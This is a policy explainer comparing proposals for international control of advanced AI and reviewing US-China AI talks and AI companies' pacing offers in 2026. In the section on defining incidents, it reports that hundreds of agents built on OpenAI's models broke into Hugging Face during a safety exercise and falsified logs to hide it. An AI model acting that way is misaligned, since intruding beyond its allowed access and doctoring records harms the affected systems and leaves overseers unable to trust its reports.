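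The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies. Votes would depend on equity, but companies would have no vote. The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

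The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need its approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

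In return, the United States would get money, talented staff and a more secure supply of chips. Forethought notes that the United States relies on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. The 2026 plan is tentative and states that many of its details are probably wrong.

### Shares in AI companies

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to companies and letting governments, funds and individuals everywhere buy shares in them. Rival states could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government would still regulate the companies and could block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

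Bostrom sees this plan as an improved version of the present system, since investors can already buy shares in several AI developers and their suppliers. It could therefore start sooner than a treaty organisation, and it would rely on property law that investors already trust. Wealthy and powerful people who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a government seizure. The plan works with one company or several. A single company could slow down for safety more easily, while several would compete and be less likely to concentrate power.

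### Benefits for countries that follow the rules

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form a club whose members commit to regulating their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits widely, and stopping outsiders from undermining the rules. The benefits could include cash, computing capacity, cheap access to AI models, or help adapting the models to local needs. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help write the terms.

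Governments would negotiate common safety standards and enforce them at home. International experts would carry out inspections, and members would review one another. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to advanced chips and software. The threat is serious because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

### An authority in the spirit of 1946

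*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) revives the idea behind the Acheson-Lilienthal report. A single international body would control the supply of something essential to advanced AI, most likely advanced chips, just as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium. Countries could still write code and analyse data themselves, but none could build the most powerful systems without the international body.

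Emery-Xu and colleagues think this would need less intrusive inspection than a limit on national projects. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a government's training run was legal, because no government would have enough chips for a large one. If the authority pulled far enough ahead, rivals might also give up trying to catch it.

But they don't recommend this plan over all others. They consider a club more feasible, in which a few major powers would keep advanced AI, agree on how to use it and prevent its spread. Such a club would fail if its members kept taking dangerous risks to get ahead of one another.

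### A halt with inspections

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the most restrictive plan. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

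The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a thousandth of Forethought's limit and about a quarter of the compute used to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Existing models could stay in use, but the treaty would cap further training of each at 10²³ operations, closing the gap that a limit on pre-training alone would leave. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that treaty proposals generally set lower limits than existing laws do.

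One proposed treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. The halt on work toward superintelligence could last for decades, until researchers had a strong record of solving safety problems.

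### The five plans compared

| Plan | What the leader gives up, and when | What rivals get | Who checks | After a breach | If the plan collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly owned project | Sole control of major decisions, and large training runs elsewhere, from the start | Limited access to AI, trade and a little equity, or more if they buy in | The project | Loss of benefits and AI trade | The United States has half the computing, and its allies have kill switches |
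| Open investment | The option to nationalise, before foreigners invest | Profits and some votes | The host government, boards and shareholders | Lawsuits, seizure of assets abroad, perhaps kill switches | The host keeps most of the expertise, and investors may lose their money |
| Chips for Peace | Some freedom to regulate as it likes and part of its gains, on joining | Access, computing or cash, if they join | National regulators, international experts and other members | Expulsion and loss of chips | Recipients may keep computing and weights |
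| International authority | National control of the most advanced AI, at a time not yet set | A say and a share of the benefits | The authority, mainly by tracking chips | Not settled | Whoever can seize the hardware gains most |
| Verified halt | Its lead, when the halt begins | An equal veto and a halt to American progress | A joint technical body and both countries' intelligence services | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Both countries still have chips and can resume training |

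### Where each plan is weakest

The jointly owned project would be most at risk just after it built AGI. The United States might then no longer need its allies' money or staff and could take over the data centres on its soil. This is the commitment problem again, which Forethought proposes to address with the kill switches and divided weights. But the kill switches would have to work inside buildings that American forces could occupy. Computers also normally have to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so the United States might capture the unencrypted weights by taking over a working data centre.

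The voting rules may also protect the allies less than they seem to. Shares owned by companies would carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23% on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or just over two-thirds of the votes. It would then need allies for major decisions only because a separate rule requires two-thirds of the founders to agree. That rule appears in the proposal's summary but not in the draft treaty in its appendix.

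The hardest question about open investment is what rivals would get from it. Bostrom suggests separating votes from profits by giving some shares 1 vote and others 1,000. If 1% of a company's shares carried 1,000 votes each, a country that owned 20% of the company, all in one-vote shares, would get a fifth of the profits but less than 2% of the votes. The American government could still stop the company from selling that country the most advanced AI. Bostrom concedes that China might continue its own projects even if it trusted the United States to respect its investment. Owning shares might make China race a little less urgently.

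O'Keefe warns that a country could join Chips for Peace, accept computing hardware and model weights, then leave and keep both. Members could avoid this by offering only access to models on their own servers, but recipients would then depend on countries that could cut them off. The threat of expulsion would also weaken if China built its own advanced chip industry. AI Frontiers objects more generally to the comparison with nuclear technology, because AI needs nothing as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium.

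The first step towards an international authority is the hardest, because a leader far ahead of its rivals has little reason to take it, as in 1946. Emery-Xu and colleagues also worry that one state could take control of the authority and shut out the others. As a safeguard, a large training run might need a digital key from each major power. They think the United States and China would more readily give each other keys to a third party's system than to their own. A cruder option is to build the authority's data centres where any major power could destroy them.

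Inspections are a weak point of the verified halt. The draft treaty would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the council unanimously approved the inspection. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Baruch tried to remove a similar veto in 1946. The veto would matter less than it seems to, because both countries would also have intelligence services, protected whistleblowers and inspectors in monitored facilities, and because using the veto would look suspicious. But neither country could be sure of getting into a secret site.

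The draft treaty would restrict research as well as hardware because better algorithms would weaken the 16-chip limit. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100 chips would take about four years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over five months. Banning the research would slow this, but a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to find than a data centre. To detect banned research, the treaty relies on auditors inside high-risk organisations, interviews with researchers and offers of asylum to whistleblowers.

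Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that major powers would accept verified limits of this kind. They find no clear case of such powers agreeing to restrict development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The 1922 naval treaty comes closest among the cases above, but its members could build cruisers and carriers instead of battleships. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, also considers traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI. It suggests an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses, though governments would find it hard to draw that line.

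### Sharing could spread dangerous capability

Most of the plans would share money, votes or access instead of a model's weights, because nobody can take weights back after handing them over. Forethought would let outsiders who follow the rules buy restricted use of the project's models, but not the weights. Rivals could still train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation, but they can already do this with the models that companies sell.

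Shared projects are also easier to spy on. Bostrom raises this concern about a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, because staff from many countries would work close to the secrets. Forethought agrees that adding countries could make security harder, but expects governments to protect the work better than private companies would. On security alone, a project with nine founders looks worse than a well-guarded American one, but it may look better than several competing companies, each of which a spy could target.

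### A joint monopoly could concentrate power

If one organisation controlled the most capable AI, whoever controlled that organisation could become extremely powerful. Forethought lists this risk among its main doubts about its own plan. It replies that the likely alternative is control by one country or company, and that members of a coalition would insist on checks because each would fear the others. This is a good argument for preferring a coalition to an American government monopoly, but a weaker one for preferring it to several regulated companies.

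Bostrom would rely on the company and the host government to restrain each other. He also compares how unequally the gains would be distributed, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92. An American government project would score 0.96 even if all Americans benefited equally, because about 96% of the world's people would get nothing. These figures measure ownership rather than control, and extra votes for founders would make control much more unequal.

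The international authority proposed in 1946 would have had the raw material for atomic bombs but no air force. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an AI authority might likewise lack the physical means to dominate the world. That lack is less reassuring for AI, because a very capable system could attack computer networks without aircraft or missiles.

A halt would not create such an owner, but governments would have to track chips and monitor researchers, and they could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it.

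### A club without China could speed up the race

Forethought's proposed project would speed up AI at first by spending more on training than companies would alone. The larger lead is meant to let the project slow down later, when the work becomes most dangerous. China might see the same spending as a reason to hurry. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

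The proposal tries to make restraint worthwhile for China by offering trade, access to AI, promises to respect its sovereignty and a share of the equity. Countries that follow the rules would share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 1% of the project without paying. It could buy more, but the United States would still have 52%. A country that expected to need decades to catch up might accept this, but China's best models are months behind, so it has good reason to ask for more. Smaller countries may object too. Hatz notes that clubs of advanced states risk dividing the world into those with the technology and those without, a long-standing complaint about nuclear rules.

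The verified halt gives China equal power from the start, which makes it fairer to China, but the United States would have to give up much more. Scher and colleagues openly accept that the United States would lose its lead. They estimate that if it paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so they consider an agreement between the two countries essential.

Emery-Xu and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that limits could make a race worse by keeping rivals close. If a leader pulls far ahead, its rivals may stop trying, but under a cap several competitors could wait just below the limit, each tempted to cheat. How serious this is depends on how quickly inspectors would notice cheating. The argument also depends on a dominant leader being safe for everyone else.

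### Threatening sabotage instead of sharing

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out a deterrence plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would restrain the leader by threatening sabotage, without any shared project. They could begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the leader's data centres. No treaty would require the leader to give anything up, and its rivals would get some protection but no share of the benefits.

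Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend deterrence as a way to manage what states would probably do anyway. They argue that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. The aim is to make the threats predictable enough that nobody has to carry them out.

Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would stay credible. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. The paper cites past sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. These examples show that sabotage is possible, but none of the targets was a superpower that could respond on the same scale, so they don't show that it would be safe between the United States and China. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*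 focuses on how hard it is to see a rival's progress. A government that misjudged its rival might act too late or attack a harmless project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is also sceptical.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to mutual deterrence, because it would slow both sides while a race speeds them up. But if developers learned to protect their projects against spies and cyberattacks, missile strikes would be the only threat left. A government would then have to choose between letting its rival finish and starting a war.

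Deterrence would therefore work better if governments told each other where their large data centres were and what they used them for. That is less disclosure than any of the sharing plans require, but it would reveal a country's most valuable targets to the rival threatening to attack them. The verified halt has a similar problem, because its final penalty is also to disrupt a violator's project. But a treaty would set the limit in advance and give an accused country a chance to show that it had not crossed it.

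## What have governments and AI companies offered or agreed so far?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had also said that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons and, according to an American official, of major military operations. Neither government had agreed to limit how capable its AI becomes, or to give the other any control over it. Some American companies went further. Anthropic delayed training its next model, but most of the companies' proposals depend on laws or agreements that would bind their rivals too.

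### From nuclear weapons to an AI dialogue

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This limited how the two countries would use AI, and it was easy to agree to because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. But AI can still influence the decision without making it, for example by misreading signs of an attack or suggesting more aggressive options, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026). According to the same analysis, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026.

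The American and Chinese governments had also held talks on AI itself in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed it again in September 2026, when Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

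Xi visited Washington a few days later. He and President Donald Trump agreed to hold a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

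The United States and China did not agree on a name. The White House said both leaders had adopted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", or SI. But the Chinese list of results, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The US and China have a more important difference over who else should have a say. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The day that article appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

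### What would count as an incident

The September agreement did not define "incident," and it was unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Agents had already done this earlier in 2026, when hundreds built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, was also interviewed and expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

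Triolo also pointed out that neither government can report an accident it doesn't know about. Each would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on, and probably hire technical staff to run the channel.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks. The channel should work better for accidents, because a government whose AI has caused one has a strong reason to explain that it did not mean to attack. But even an honest report could reveal a weakness in the sender's systems or show how advanced a secret project is. This is a small-scale example of the trade-off between transparency and security. Triolo thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information.

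### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would be a real but fairly safe exchange of information, because a country can explain how it looks for dangerous abilities without revealing how to build them.

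Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it isn't clear whether officials held the promised session of the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety but doesn't mention a separate session, and neither do reports of what Trump and Bessent said afterwards. The two presidents did discuss AI, so the countries may have counted the summit itself as the session.

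The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describes it in two ways: that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Only the first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, since the second would let a drone choose its own targets once a general had ordered the operation.

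According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark that AI must always remain under human control. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would still be involved in the decision, but might do little more than approve it.

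Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about them or when the two countries would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change from September, when he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

### Why this is not arms control

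War on the Rocks classifies the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to communicate better and avoid an accidental war. An arms control agreement would limit what each country could build or do, usually with some way to check compliance. The dialogue and the incident channel don't restrain either country's AI, change which country is ahead, or include verification or penalties.

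The model is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. They used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misunderstanding each other. In 1987 they added centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, which from 2013 also handled crises over computer networks. The hotline is good evidence that bitter rivals can communicate in a crisis, but both countries went on building nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War, so it offers little evidence about whether rivals will accept limits.

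Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, the year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. War on the Rocks argues that such a withdrawal can be a useful warning, because other countries notice the change in behaviour.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on for now, VOA reported. The United States still has a lead to protect, while China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, and so expects to get more by waiting.

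### Chips and export controls

Both governments tightened control over their own technology while they talked. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules targeted data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power they can't buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule on chip access took effect on the day the presidents met.

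China can still buy some American chips under licence. The most advanced of these is the H200, a second-tier design from the chipmaker Nvidia. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China wants to develop its own, and that China was probably many years behind. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, but conceded that China would then make them itself.

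Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. The United States therefore had something valuable to offer in return for limits on Chinese AI. The summits have produced no such trade, and Washington has tightened the controls instead. Chips sold to China would be hard to recover if such a deal broke down, the same problem O'Keefe raised about sharing hardware through a club.

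China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already made public, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly intended to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology policy, reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

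As a follower, China has less to protect than the leader, but it has some reason to guard its best work as the gap narrows. The exemptions also fit its offer to share AI with other countries. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as a way for China to appeal to developing countries by promising to share AI. China loses little by giving away models that are already public, and doing so weakens the American companies that charge for theirs. Giving them away is therefore weak evidence that China would share its lead if it had one.

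### Why neither government will slow down

American officials say they can't slow down because China might win. Bessent said in September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", and that even the large American defence budget would not protect the country, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. In November he said that a lead for American companies was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He also thinks regulation would hold back American innovation and destroy much of the technology's potential.

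The first reason is a good argument against the United States slowing down alone, but not against a slowdown that binds both countries, which could leave it just as far ahead. To reject that too, American officials would need to show that China would refuse or cheat. They have some grounds for suspicion, because the American agencies that accused Chinese companies of distilling American models in September said the Chinese government may have known. But copying a company's product is different from breaking a treaty, and nobody has yet asked China to sign a treaty on slowing down.

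China's reasons are less explicit. Trump said in September that China also wanted to leave AI as it was, but Xi spoke the same day of a responsibility to keep it under human control. In the official accounts of the two summits, Xi talks about misuse and human control but not the pace of development. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", so China has no obvious wish to stop while it is in second place.

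If Beijing reasons about AI as it does about nuclear weapons, it would probably object to a limit that kept its AI permanently behind. After the Shenzhen meeting, Global Times said that three-way negotiations on nuclear arms would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, made a similar complaint at the UN Security Council in September. Its foreign minister warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

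Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. This is a fair description of American policy, and Soviet diplomats said much the same about the Baruch Plan.

### What the companies have offered

People who work in AI have asked for more than their governments have agreed to. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The letter came from individual employees, so it didn't commit their companies.

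On 23 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the UN Security Council. Roytburg reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build ways to verify one another's promises, and then a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

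Amodei had called for a slowdown earlier that month, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. He gave details on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants American law to require risk assessments and outside testing of the most advanced models, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

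The wait could reduce the United States' lead. If each day of waiting delayed American progress by a full day and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a single 90-day wait would erase almost all of the three-month lead over the best Chinese open-weight model. The loss would probably be much smaller, because a company could keep working with its older models in the meantime.

Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law:

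- It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The delay does not cover smaller-scale research, which limits its effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published in December, the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks without the main training run. This estimate could be well off, but it is plausible that capabilities would be delayed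 by much less time than the training run, since researchers can keep improving their methods and apply them when training resumes.

A delay of a few days still has some value as a signal, because Anthropic acted first and without requiring its competitors to do the same. But it gave up very little, so a rival can't learn much from the delay about what Anthropic would do if it had to give up a lot to slow down.

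### A limit based on predicting text

On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

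OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate, and it gives a single number that companies could compare if they all used the same text and adjusted for how their models divide it up.

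Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without improving its ability to predict ordinary text.

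Something similar happened after 1922, when the main navies limited battleships and aircraft carriers and then competed in cruisers. Kaplan's objection is therefore serious, especially as post-training already uses so much of the leading companies' computing. But he was criticising the measure, not the idea of a limit. Publishing the figures, as he did, was also useful, because companies can't negotiate over a number they keep secret.

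Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves open who would decide whether a company's safeguards were adequate. If each company decides for itself, the limit will not restrain a company in a hurry. If the companies decide together, each will be judging a competitor's main product.

### Regulatory capture and collusion

Critics accuse the companies of using safety to protect their business. Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent has told Congress that large AI companies must not capture regulation because this would stop innovation. He would rather expand open models.

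The charge has some merit. Outside testing and resident evaluators cost a large company a small share of its income, but could be a serious burden for a new competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and strict rules on testing might be hardest to meet for developers who publish their weights. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that he feared control by a few companies and countries more than powerful AI itself. When his staff tried to use American models to defend against the attack by OpenAI's agents, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they turned to an open Chinese model.

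But regulatory capture does not explain the whole plan. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would have little reason to ask for a compulsory wait on its own strongest models, or to let the government stop its training runs, because both measures would mainly restrict the leading companies.

On 18 September, the Associated Press reported, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and a promise to build less capable AI could look like such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, a November survey by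 the US Chamber of Commerce, most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

The two accusations leave a cautious company with few options. If it asks for a law that binds everyone, critics call this regulatory capture. If it makes an agreement with its rivals, customers may sue. It can lawfully slow down alone, as Anthropic did, but then its competitors gain. Guidance from regulators would help with private agreements among American companies, but it wouldn't affect Chinese ones.

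Some critics think the companies have offered too little. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers pointed out that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Rivals have little reason to rely on a company's promises if it can withdraw them when they become inconvenient.

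### Has any leader offered to give up its advantage?

| Offer or agreement | Kind | What the leader would give up | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Limit on use | Almost nothing | None, and no way to check |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Talk | Nothing | None |
| Incident channel and exchange of testing practices | Information-sharing | Some secrecy about accidents and methods | Both sides must agree on what to report |
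| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Limit on use | Fully autonomous major operations | Unwritten, with no way to check |
| Anthropic's delay | Limit on development | At least six weeks on one training run | None |
| Amodei's proposed law | Limit on development | Freedom to train, and 60 to 90 days before some uses of a new model | Congress must pass it, and it would bind American rivals |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Limit on development | Freedom to build beyond an agreed level | Other companies must agree |

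No government has offered to share control of its most advanced AI with a rival. The United States has not offered to give up its lead on any terms, and American officials now describe keeping it as a goal in itself. Under the Baruch Plan, by contrast, the United States publicly promised to give up the atomic bomb eventually if its conditions were met.

The companies have offered more than the government, but they have not offered to let China catch up. Amodei wants American companies to slow down by less than their lead over Chinese companies. His proposed law would transfer some control from companies to the US government. That is a concession by Anthropic, but it would give China no say. Altman and Brockman's plan could cover companies everywhere if Chinese developers chose to join and others could check their figures.

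Only Anthropic has given up something without asking for anything in return, and the AI Futures Project estimates that what it gave up was worth a few days. The US and Chinese governments will have another chance to define their guardrails in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
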